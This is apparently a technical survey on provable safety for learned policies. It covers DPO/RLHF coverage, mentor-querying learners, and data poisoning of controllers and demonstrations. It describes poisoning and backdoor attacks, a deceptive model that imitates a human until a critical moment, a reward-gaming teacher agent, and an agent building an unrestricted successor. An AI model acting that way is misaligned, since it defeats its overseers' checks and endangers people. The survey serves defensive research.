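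In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. With β = 1, the best policy has probabilities of 73, 27 and 0 percent. DPO compares only y₁ with y₂, so it gives the same score to a policy with probabilities of 7.3, 2.7 and 90 percent. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even if its implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are nearly exact, including the constant. If both rewards are too low by 0.1, about 10 percent of the probability goes to y₃, which makes the divergence from the reference policy, and therefore the penalty, infinite.

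Song and colleagues use a coverage coefficient to describe what each method needs. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all questions and answers, of the probability a policy gives an answer to the probability the reference policy gives it, π(y)/π_ref(y). Global coverage means that this ratio is at most C for every possible policy. They prove that DPO cannot guarantee any performance without global coverage, and that with it the shortfall is of order C·√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implied reward on the reference policy's answers. A real language model gives almost every answer some probability, but if it gives even one answer a probability of one in a million, C is at least a million.

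RLHF needs only partial coverage, meaning a limit on the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. This result assumes that the learned rewards are bounded. If no learned reward exceeds R′ in absolute value, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, so only policies within that limit matter. Without the bound, the reward model could give y₃ an enormous reward, and RLHF would fail as DPO does. Developers commonly enforce such a bound by clipping or normalizing rewards during training.

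The new answers in RLHF come without new human judgments, so they add no information about y₃. They let the penalty act on what the model actually generates. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds the same penalty to DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44 to 51 percent and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49.

They left open whether it is enough for the reference policy to cover the best policy alone, and conjectured that it isn't for standard RLHF, because a small average divergence still allows very large probability ratios on single answers. However, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that covering the best policy is enough if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because every policy that could be optimal under the penalty then stays within a factor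 of e^(1/β) of the reference policy on every answer. They also proved that the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The result also covers cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent.

This protection weakens as β gets smaller. The factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, which could raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 2 percent. The goal in all of these guarantees also includes the penalty, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still almost never give y₃, even if y₃ is the answer people would like best.

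## Can a learner recognize that its data are insufficient and ask for help?

Most of the guarantees so far require enough data before the policy runs. A learner that can consult an expert during operation may need less. For example, the data from the expert who never left one axis were not enough to certify any controller, but a learner that can ask for help could still use them until the second state component moves away from zero.

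The learner then applies the informativity test to one situation at a time. If some action is acceptable under every candidate that still fits the data, the learner takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help. Unlike in DAgger, the learner asks before it acts, which matters when a single mistake may be irrecoverable. It is hard to design a test that detects the dangerous gaps in the data without making the learner ask constantly.

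### Acting only where the plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner in an environment that never resets. The learner starts with a list of demonstrator models, each with a prior weight. Each model assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next action based on everything that has happened so far. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the models that predicted the action well.

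Before each step, the learner ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, so a smaller α keeps more models. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to choose the action instead.

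Suppose a driving learner keeps two models of the demonstrator. One assigns a probability of 70 percent to braking and 30 percent to steering, and the other assigns 60 and 40. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities and asks for help the rest of the time, so it brakes with probability 60 percent, steers with 30 percent and asks with 10 percent. If one model assigned 100 percent to braking and the other 100 percent to steering, the lower probability for each action would be zero and the learner would always ask. If the models assign the same probabilities, it never asks, even in a situation the demonstrator has never faced.

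Deliberately underestimating the probabilities makes the learner safe. If the true demonstrator is among the kept models, no minimum can exceed the true probability, so the learner never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take. Let θ be the probability that the learner asks for help at a given step. An action can come from the learner or from the demonstrator's answer, so its total probability is at most (1 + θ) times its probability under the demonstrator. If the values of θ add up to at most K over a run, these factors multiply to at most e^K. With K = 5, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator has at most about a 1 in 6,700 chance under the learner. This bound assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react the same way whoever chose the action.

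Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among the kept models for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. The expected number of queries in T steps therefore grows at most like T^(2/3), so queries become rarer but may never stop. They use these results to bound the probability, under the learner, of any event that has probability p under the demonstrator. For a fixed run length and very small p, this bound shrinks only like 1/ln(1/p)³, so squaring p lowers the bound by a factor of about eight.

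In a simulated example of the method, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The agent chooses four yes-or-no features per client, each with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

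The evidence that queries are rare in practice comes from the simulation alone, not from the theorem on queries. With these settings, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway.

### Objections to the assumptions

Like the other certificates, this one requires the true model to be in the model class. If no model on the list matches the demonstrator, all the kept models may predict the same action, one the demonstrator would never take, and the learner will take it without asking for help. The designer also has to set α well below the true model's prior weight, which is unknown, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it.

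The prior weight also affects how many queries the learner needs. Paul Christiano raised a case with N hypotheses about the human and N potentially catastrophic decisions in response to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), which presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum. If each wrong hypothesis mispredicts the human at a different decision, each query eliminates only one of them. Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it unrealistic, at least early on, when one observation typically rules out a large share of the models. Christiano was less confident, because a harmful model that imitates the human until a critical moment could be simpler to specify than the honest one. If it is 100 bits simpler, its prior weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times as large, and a number of queries proportional to that ratio is infeasible.

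In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a less demanding rule for deterministic models and two possible actions. If harmful models hold at most a share ε of the prior weight, the learner can act whenever the models favoring one action outweigh those favoring the other by more than ε, because harmful models have too little weight to create that lead. Otherwise, it asks for help. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for deterministic humans, as long as ε isn't too large compared with the true model's weight.

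Another commenter objected that imitation can't do much better than the demonstrator, so developers would abandon it for any method that can. Cohen agreed, and replied that the method solves the prediction half of the problem and that a capable agent also needs planning.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, later combined the two by letting an agent maximize reward while limiting its KL divergence from an imitator. If the imitator gives an action probability q, always taking that action gives a divergence of ln(1/q). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models, so in a new situation it may give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something the demonstrator would never do. The agent can then do it every time if the limit allows a divergence of 6.9.

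In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching in 89 percent of comparisons.

The cautious imitator closes this loophole. It never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. Giving any probability to an action the demonstrator would never take makes the KL divergence infinite. The agent can still outperform the demonstrator by more often choosing the best actions the demonstrator might take. But nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues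 are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of a few trained models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble includes all the relevant hypotheses.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Distances between inputs can replace Bayesian weights. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a learner that receives an input x at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, whose policy is πᵐ. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner never observes payoffs, only the mentor's answers.

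The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, so a payoff of 0.999 at every step leaves a 37 percent chance over 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the learner needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

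|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

The left side compares the right answer for x with the answer the mentor gave for x′. Reusing an answer from a nearby input can therefore do only a little harm. This resembles the Lipschitz condition behind covering nets, but the learner doesn't need to know L and collects data only around inputs that occur.

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps with a query goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. Suppose inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. A coin flip decides which of two actions is right in each section. The wrong action is harmless at the section's edges and, with L = 1, adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 at its middle. Over a million steps, a learner with 1,000 queries knows the right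 action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000.

The learner fails because the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help it predict the answer in the next. Suppose instead that the mentor's action changes only once between 0 and 1, at an unknown point. One of the algorithms in the same paper divides the range into 10,000 intervals, queries the mentor once in each interval it encounters, and repeats the answer there. After using an interval 100 times, it splits the interval in half and queries again. Over a million steps, it makes at most 50,000 queries, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 4 percentage points below the mentor's.

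The general theorem covers mentor policies from any known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One sufficient condition is finite Littlestone dimension, which means that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner that sees the right answer after every step. Finite VC dimension is also sufficient if the inputs aren't too concentrated. VC dimension measures how freely the policies can combine actions across inputs. The algorithm follows a standard learning method but asks for help whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the proposed action on a similar input. The standard method keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking for help in these cases limits the harm from each mistake.

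### Irreversible choices

Avoiding catastrophe is only part of doing a task well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where actions change later states, possibly permanently. In its simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner without help can't tell which is which until it has made an irreversible choice, but a single query is enough to avoid this problem.

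They run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards, so a learner stuck in the bad state keeps falling further behind. Under similar assumptions, now applied to the probabilities of the next state, both the reward shortfall and the number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. The rate is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for states with n components, up to constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10. With ten components, the guarantee allows queries at about half of all steps, even before the constants are included. The mentor still has to provide the coverage that the data lack, although Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations would reduce this work.

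Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use expected reward to test for unfamiliarity. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that has long received good rewards can therefore gain little and lose a lot by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −L from then on is enough to trigger the handover. The agent also lets mentors take over at random times, less and less often, to learn from them.

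This agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor at almost all steps. The safety theorem covers events that a short computer program can recognize. If L is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause such an event before a mentor has caused it. Each additional bit in the program doubles the required L, and the bound on the number of handovers is proportional to L. The rule also blocks new events that are harmless, and no computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the restriction, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

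### Two X-rays that look alike

Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy for spots larger than 3.05 mm and sends other patients home. The learner has asked about a 3.0 mm spot, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If the learner treats any spot within 0.2 mm of one it has asked about as familiar, it may send this patient home too. If that raises the risk of irreparable harm by 30 percentage points, L must be at least 3 per millimetre. For the same increase between spots of 3.049 and 3.051 mm, L must be at least 150 per millimetre, and if the risk jumps at the threshold, no finite L is large enough.

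Plaut and colleagues use a similar pair of spots to argue that a better description of the inputs would place the two cases far apart. The learner needs only a reliable measure of how far a new case is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But whoever builds this measure has to know, at least implicitly, where small differences matter.

Without local generalization, even very simple mentor policies are unsafe to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove this for a mentor who takes one action inside a single interval and the other action everywhere else, when any mistake is fatal. If the interval is one of 10,000 equal sections and the learner can ask for help 1,000 times in a million steps, about 100 inputs will fall in the interval, but there is about a 90 percent chance that the learner won't ask about any of them.

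The Bayesian learner, by contrast, asks about the second patient, however similar the images look, because models with thresholds of 3.05 and 3.2 mm both fit the first answer but disagree about that patient. It fails if it receives sizes rounded to the nearest millimetre. Both patients then have the same input, and the doctor seems to order biopsies at random. The learner's models can come to agree on the proportion of these patients who get a biopsy, after which it stops asking and sends home some who need one. The doctor's real rule was never among its models, because the rule depends on the unrounded sizes, which the learner doesn't have.

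### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If a mentor has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's regret is 4 percentage points, the learner's chance is 86 percent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no nearly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to deploy the system. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule, so a doctor who answers the same question differently on different days violates the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues' method allows the demonstrator to make random choices, but it also copies the demonstrator's regular mistakes. In Ebtekar and Cohen's work, a single harmful act by a mentor ends the guarantee that the agent won't cause the same kind of event.

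The theorems also assume that the answer arrives before the learner has to act. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while a remote operator takes two seconds to reply. The car needs something safe to do in the meantime, such as braking within a set of states where it can remain without help, and that fallback needs its own certificate. Kosoy's proposal explicitly assumes that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, and she noted that this assumption should be questioned. Christiano worried that many AI systems might stop and wait at the same moment.

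If nobody answers, the cautious imitator has no action to take with its leftover probability, so Cohen and colleagues let it refuse to act. That is acceptable for a program that drafts letters, but not for one that flies an aircraft, which can't stop in midair. Plaut and colleagues leave cautious learning without a mentor to future work. They suggest that an agent might learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as a person does after food poisoning.

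## How do altered data defeat a controller's certificate?

A certificate covers the real system only if that system belongs to the consistent set. Someone who alters the recorded data before the engineer uses it can push the real system out of that set without touching the machine. The engineer then finds a policy that provably works for every system that fits the altered data, but the real system isn't one of them.

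Suppose the real system is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), and the engineer knows only that it has the form a·x(t) + u(t). The record contains one exact transition, from state 1 to state 0.5 with zero input. If an attacker changes the recorded 0.5 to 2.5, only a = 2.5 fits. The engineer concludes that the system is unstable and chooses u = −2.5x, which would bring the apparent system to zero in one step. On the real system, this policy gives x(t+1) = −2x(t), so deviations that would have died out without control double in size at every step.

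Allowing for noise helps only if the assumed bound is large enough. Altering the data has the same effect on the record as adding a disturbance. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) proves that the true system stays in the consistent set exactly when the original and added disturbances together stay within the bound.

In the example, the extra disturbance is 2. If the engineer assumes a bound of 0.3, a lies in [2.2, 2.8], and u = −2.5x gets a certificate that doesn't apply to the real system. If the engineer assumes a bound of 2, a lies in [0.5, 4.5]. This interval includes the true value, so the larger bound prevents the false certificate. But the interval is wider than 2, so no single gain works for every value in it, and the engineer gets no certificate.

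Losing a certificate is usually less dangerous than getting a false one. Suppose b is also unknown, and the record has another transition where input 1 moved the state from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes the two results to 2.5 and 0, the record fits the system x(t+1) = 2.5x(t), which no input can affect. The engineer finds no controller and can collect new data or leave the machine switched off. If the attacker changes only the 0.5 to 2.5, the engineer gets a false certificate for u = −2.5x and has no reason not to use that controller.

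A false certificate doesn't always lead to failure. If the attacker had changed 0.5 to 0.9, the engineer might have chosen u = −0.9x, which multiplies the real state by −0.4 and so stabilizes it by luck.

### Attacks that need no model of the system

Russo and Proutiere (2021) ran the first experiments on poisoning data-driven control in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*. They simulated a flexible transmission and designed its controllers with virtual reference feedback tuning, which fits a controller to recorded data so that the closed loop imitates a chosen reference. Their attacker knew the method but not the system. The attacker made 88.9 percent of 512 simulated closed loops unstable by changing the input record by up to 20 percent of its size and the output record by up to 5.7 percent. Random noise of up to 20 percent on the inputs did little harm. When the attacker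 could change only the outputs, almost no loops became unstable.

The engineer's inputs in these runs varied randomly at every step, which made the data rich enough for identification but didn't protect the controller. With a simple step input, attacks under the same limits made only 1.6 percent of the loops unstable, compared with 47 percent under other limits. Russo and Proutiere wondered whether informative data might even help the attacker.

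They computed their attacks by numerical search, which didn't guarantee success. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, prove that an attack can be guaranteed to succeed under certain assumptions. The attacker must have the recorded inputs and states and be able to change the states before the engineer uses them, but doesn't need to know A, B or the engineer's design method. The theorem assumes that the true system is controllable, that the inputs are persistently exciting, and that the engineer picks a linear policy that stabilizes whatever system the altered record describes.

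In the theorem, the altered record describes a system with A + δ·I in place of A and with the same B, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number. If δ is at least 2 in magnitude, every gain K that stabilizes the apparent system destabilizes the real one. This is because the apparent closed loop is A + B·K + δ·I, so each of its eigenvalues equals a true closed-loop eigenvalue plus δ. The apparent eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, so the true ones have magnitude above |δ| − 1, which is at least 1.

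In the scalar example, δ = 2. Gains between −3.5 and −1.5 stabilize the apparent system, and gains between −1.5 and 0.5 stabilize the real one, so no gain stabilizes both. Digge and colleagues prove that a uniform shift smaller than 2 always leaves some gains that do. With a shift of 1.9, for example, the two ranges overlap between −1.5 and −1.4. An engineer may easily miss this overlap, because the obvious choice, u = −2.4x, still makes the real state grow by a factor of 1.9 per step. Digge and colleagues also suggest that smaller alterations might succeed if they target particular directions.

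Internal consistency checks may find nothing wrong, because the altered record can be an exact trajectory of the apparent system under the recorded inputs. The apparent system is controllable whenever the true one is, so the rank condition for identification holds. Exactly one linear system then fits the record without error, and a solver can find a controller for it. An independent check of the certificate would also succeed, because the controller does stabilize the apparent system.

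Digge and colleagues simulated this with 15 samples from a model of a chemical reactor with four state components. A standard data-driven method returned a controller that gave every eigenvalue of the true closed loop a magnitude above 1. Adding random errors of up to 0.05 during data collection did not change the result.

Such an attack may be detectable because the altered values become so large. If the scalar system starts at 1 and runs for ten steps without input, the true state falls to about 0.001, while the altered record grows to about 9,500. The altered trajectory also grew exponentially in the reactor simulation. An engineer who knows that nothing unusual happened during the experiment would notice this growth, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record.

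### Making good data look uninformative

An attacker can also remove the information an engineer needs. In an example from Russo, the engineer excites a system with random inputs, and the attacker replaces the recorded inputs with other random numbers from the same distribution. Statistical tests of the inputs find nothing wrong. But the new numbers are unrelated to how the system moved, so the estimated effect of the input, whose true value is 0.5, shrinks toward zero as the record gets longer. An engineer who knows that the input affects the system could still become suspicious.

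*Data Poisoning Attacks on Informativity for Observability* (Takaki, Cetinkaya and Ishii, 2026) establishes how small such an alteration can be for one property and one class of alterations. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its state from sensor readings over time, and strongly observable if this is possible even without knowing the inputs. The data are informative for strong observability if every system consistent with them is strongly observable. An attacker therefore succeeds by altering the data so that they are consistent with even one system that is not strongly observable.

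For data without noise, the theorem gives a lower bound on the total size of the change:

size of the change ≥ d·σ

Here d measures how close the consistent systems come to being unobservable, and σ, the smallest singular value of X₋, measures how strongly the recorded states vary in their weakest direction. Experiments that move the state strongly in all directions raise this bound, but they offer little protection if d is close to zero, because the system is then already nearly unobservable.

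The paper's example is a chain of five nodes, with sensors measuring the first two. With 100 steps of data, changing the recorded next states by 0.37 percent of their overall size is enough to defeat the certificate. Node 2 accounts for about 96 percent of the sum of squared changes. In the chain described by the altered data, nodes 3 and 4 can move together so that their effects on node 2 cancel, and the sensors do not detect the movement.

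A change of 0.37 percent is easy to overlook, but Takaki and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can detect it in a continuous record. Each state in such a record appears twice, as the result of one step and as the start of the next. The attack changes only the results, so comparing the two copies reveals it.

### Allowing for errors in every recorded number

The noisy stabilization test described earlier allows for disturbances but treats the recorded states and inputs as exact. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Kaminaga and Sasahara, 2026) allows for errors in the states, the inputs and the next states, and assumes a bound on all these errors together. The enlarged consistent set contains every pair (A, B) that fits the record after some correction within the bound, and the task is to find one controller that stabilizes all of them.

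The method was developed for noise, but its proof doesn't depend on what caused the errors. If an attacker's changes and the ordinary errors together stay within the bound, the true system stays in the set and the certificate covers it.

The enlarged set can have an awkward shape because the unknown A multiplies any error in a recorded state. In the scalar example, the altered record contains a state of 1 followed by a state of 2.5, with zero input. Let e be the largest allowed combined size of the errors in these two readings (the root of the sum of their squares). A value of a is then consistent if

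(2.5 − a)² ≤ e²·(1 + a²)

The true value, a = 0.5, satisfies this only if e is at least 1.79. With e = 1.8, the consistent values are all those above about 0.49 and all those below about −2.73. This set is not convex, because it contains −3 and 1 but not their midpoint, −1. It is in two pieces because, with errors this large, the state recorded as 1 could really have been a small positive or a small negative number. Getting from there to a state near 2.5 takes an a that is large in magnitude, positive in the first case and negative in the second.

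The matrix S-lemma, which let the noisy test avoid checking infinitely many systems, doesn't apply to such sets. Earlier work on measurement errors avoided the problem by assuming that the signal was large compared with the errors, which guarantees a convex set. Kaminaga and Sasahara prove a version of the lemma without this assumption. Its only condition on the consistent set is that it is not empty. Its other conditions concern the set of systems that a given K stabilizes with a given Lyapunov matrix P, and that set always meets them.

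The key step is a proof that the consistent set must be convex if a single K and P stabilize every system in it. An engineer can therefore run the test on any record, whether or not the consistent set is convex. If it isn't, the test correctly finds no solution, because no single K and P stabilize the whole set. In the scalar case, for example, a = 1 requires a gain between −2 and 0, and a = −3 requires one between 2 and 4, so no single gain stabilizes both. The test is exact for a common P if the errors can affect every component of the next state, as in the usual noise models. For some other error patterns, it may miss a controller that exists.

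Protecting against larger errors requires a stronger signal. Suppose the engineer starts the scalar system at 10 instead of 1, so that the true next state is 5, and the attacker again adds 2. With e = 1.8, the record of 10 followed by 7 restricts a to values between about 0.50 and 0.95. The set is now a single interval that includes the true value, and u = −0.7x stabilizes every system in it.

This works because the attacker's change stayed the same size while the signal grew. The attack that Digge and colleagues analyze, however, grows with the state. It would change the 5 to 25, and e would then have to be about 17.9, larger than the starting state, to include the true system. The defense therefore protects against an attacker whose changes have a known maximum size, but not against one who can change the record by any amount.

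In general, the recorded states and inputs must vary at least as much as the bound allows their errors to vary, in every direction that errors can affect. The data need not vary at all in directions that are free of errors. For example, Kaminaga and Sasahara used five samples to certify a controller for a transport aircraft model with four state components and two inputs, although identifying the model takes at least six. The second input was zero throughout and recorded without error, and the certified controller doesn't use it.

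In tests on the same aircraft with 10 to 1,000 samples, the average guaranteed performance improved with longer records and approached what would be possible if the system were known. The averages include only the records from which the method could find a controller.

How the errors are described also matters. If each recorded number has its own error limit, the method replaces these limits with one ellipsoid containing all the allowed errors. The smallest ellipsoid is not always the best. With 20 samples and limits of roughly 0.0016 to 0.0025 per number, choosing the ellipsoid and the controller together succeeded over 75 percent more often than choosing a small ellipsoid first.

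### What can trusted measurements reveal?

If the attacker can change part of the record by any amount, no analysis of the record alone can certify that it is clean. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves this for a setting in which the inputs and some sensor records are in protected storage but the other sensor records are not. A clean record from one system can be identical to an altered record from another, so a detector must either raise a false alarm on the clean record or miss the altered one. The scalar example has the same problem, because a system with a = 2.5 would move from 1 to 2.5 without any tampering.

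Unprotected records are useless for worst-case guarantees, so the engineer can't certify that a quantity stays within its limits if its record is unprotected. Knowing that the attacker altered only a few sensor records doesn't help unless the engineer also knows how the sensors relate to the state.

New measurements can restore some of the altered data. Shinohara and colleagues start with a controller that uses only the protected records, while the engineer takes fresh readings from all sensors. Once the inputs during operation have varied enough, the engineer can use these readings to reconstruct part of the old record exactly, provided the protected sensors are enough to determine the state. The controller can then use all the sensors. The method assumes exact measurements and an attacker who cannot alter the fresh readings. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both old and new data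 to future work.

A short trial can reveal a false certificate before deployment. Suppose the engineer assumes a noise bound of 0.3 and tests u = −2.5x from a state of 1. Every system in the false consistent set, with a between 2.2 and 2.8, would move to within 0.6 of zero. The real system moves to about −2, so one trusted measurement is enough to show that the certificate is false.

A more cautious trial from 0.1 takes longer to expose the error. If there is no disturbance, the state moves to −0.2, which is still within the 0.33 that the false set allows, and then to 0.4, just outside the allowed 0.36. A smaller starting state makes the trial less dangerous, but it also makes it easier for noise to hide the error at first.

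With several state components, the trial must also visit the directions that the attacker altered. If the attacker changed only how the second component evolves, and that component stays at zero during the trial, the measurements will match the predictions. For a linear system without noise, trusted transitions from n independent states under the new controller would show whether the predictions are correct in every direction. But those transitions would also be enough to certify the controller without the old record.

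## How many bad samples can learning from demonstrations and feedback tolerate?

Control engineers can often bound the size of errors in recorded data. With demonstrations and human judgments, it is easier to bound the number of bad samples, because a single false demonstration can contain an error of any size.

Even one bad sample can invalidate a proof. The simplest argument for behavior cloning uses a consistent set, which contains every candidate policy that reproduces all N demonstrations. One false demonstration removes the true expert from this set and may leave it empty. We can fix this by assuming that at most k demonstrations are bad and keeping every policy that disagrees with at most k of them. The true expert then stays in the set, but so do some worse policies.

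### Tolerating a share of bad data

Suppose an attacker altered k of the N demonstrations, a share ε = k/N. A policy that disagrees with at most k of the recorded demonstrations disagrees with at most 2k of the expert's originals, or a share 2ε. It may disagree with the expert more often on new runs, but this gap is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 clean demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the bound on the departure rate was 1.7 percent. If 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations are bad, a standard tail bound gives about 7 percent. If 1 percent of a million demonstrations are bad, it gives about 2.1 percent. More data cannot bring the bound below 2 percent while the share of bad demonstrations stays at 1 percent.

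The factor of 2 reflects a real weakness. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) considers a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors. An attacker who can corrupt a share of the data just above half the target error rate can push this learner's error above the target. The attacker needs to change only slightly more than half of the labels in a group of similar cases, because the wrong answer for the whole group then fits the data better than the right one.

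The group can be rare and important. Suppose 100,000 driving demonstrations include 20 in which a child runs into the road, and an attacker changes 11 of these so that the driver keeps going. A learner that follows the majority in each situation will keep going too. It departs from the expert in only 0.02 percent of runs, which is within the bound of 2ε, but it fails every time a child runs into the road. A guarantee that holds for a given share of bad data limits the average error, but not the error on any particular input.

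### Corrupted preferences and coverage

The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. Suppose people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. If 5 percent of the comparisons of this pair are bad, the recorded preference for y₁ can range from 69 to 74 percent, and the estimated reward difference from 0.82 to 1.07. Collecting more comparisons does not narrow these ranges if 5 percent of them are still bad.

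The range widens if the pair is rare. Suppose the data contain 10,000 comparisons, 500 of them bad, and only 950 of the genuine ones concern y₁ and y₂. An attacker who uses all 500 on this pair can move the recorded share to anywhere between 48 and 82 percent. The estimated difference would lie between −0.08 and 1.54, so the learner may rank the two answers in the wrong order. For small amounts of corruption, the error is roughly proportional to ε divided by the pair's share of the data.

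General theorems therefore need coverage assumptions. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes an attacker can corrupt a fraction ε of the preference labels, the descriptions of the compared runs, or both. It reduces the problem to reinforcement learning from a fixed, partly corrupted data set, for which robust methods already existed.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to several agents with different rewards. Its strongest assumption, uniform coverage, requires the differences between compared runs to cover every feature that affects the reward, and the runs themselves to cover how actions change the state. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the second kind of coverage, because its data include the rewards.

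### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a certificate for individual inputs. The method splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A bad sample can affect only the model trained on its part.

Suppose the data is split into 1,000 parts with one model trained on each, and 700 models vote for one answer and 300 for another. In the worst case, each inserted sample moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 199 insertions the vote would still be 501 to 499, so 199 bad samples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. With 200, the vote could be tied at 500 each, and the outcome would depend on the rule for breaking ties.

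Altering a sample amounts to deleting it and inserting another, possibly in a different part, so it can change two votes. The same margin therefore protects against only 99 altered samples. Even a unanimous vote can tolerate at most half as many insertions as there are parts.

The proof requires that the part each sample is assigned to depend only on the sample itself, because otherwise inserting one sample could move many others to new parts. Training on the same data must also always give the same result. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the data or the quality of the models.

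*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a specific trigger. If clean models ignore the trigger, only models trained on bad samples can react to it.

The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. In the driving example, at most 20 of the 1,000 models would have been trained on an example of a child running into the road. The rest would have to infer from other situations that they should brake, and if most of them failed, the certificate would show that the wrong action is stable.

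### What the votes cost

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table shows how many changes the certificate tolerates for at least half of the test images.

| Parts | Accuracy | Insertions or deletions tolerated | Accuracy if only labels can be bad | Label changes tolerated |
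|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | none | 89% | 392 |

The results are much better when only the labels can be bad, because each model can then learn from all the images while using only the labels from its own part of the data. The same might be true of preference data if a developer generated the answers and outsiders only judged them.

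On handwritten digits, an easier task, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each were right only half the time individually. Together they were 93 percent accurate, and for at least half of the test images they tolerated 509 insertions or deletions of training images.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that voting can require storing thousands of models and running all of them for every prediction, as well as thousands of times more data than a single model needs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each sample to train several models, chosen by a fixed rule.

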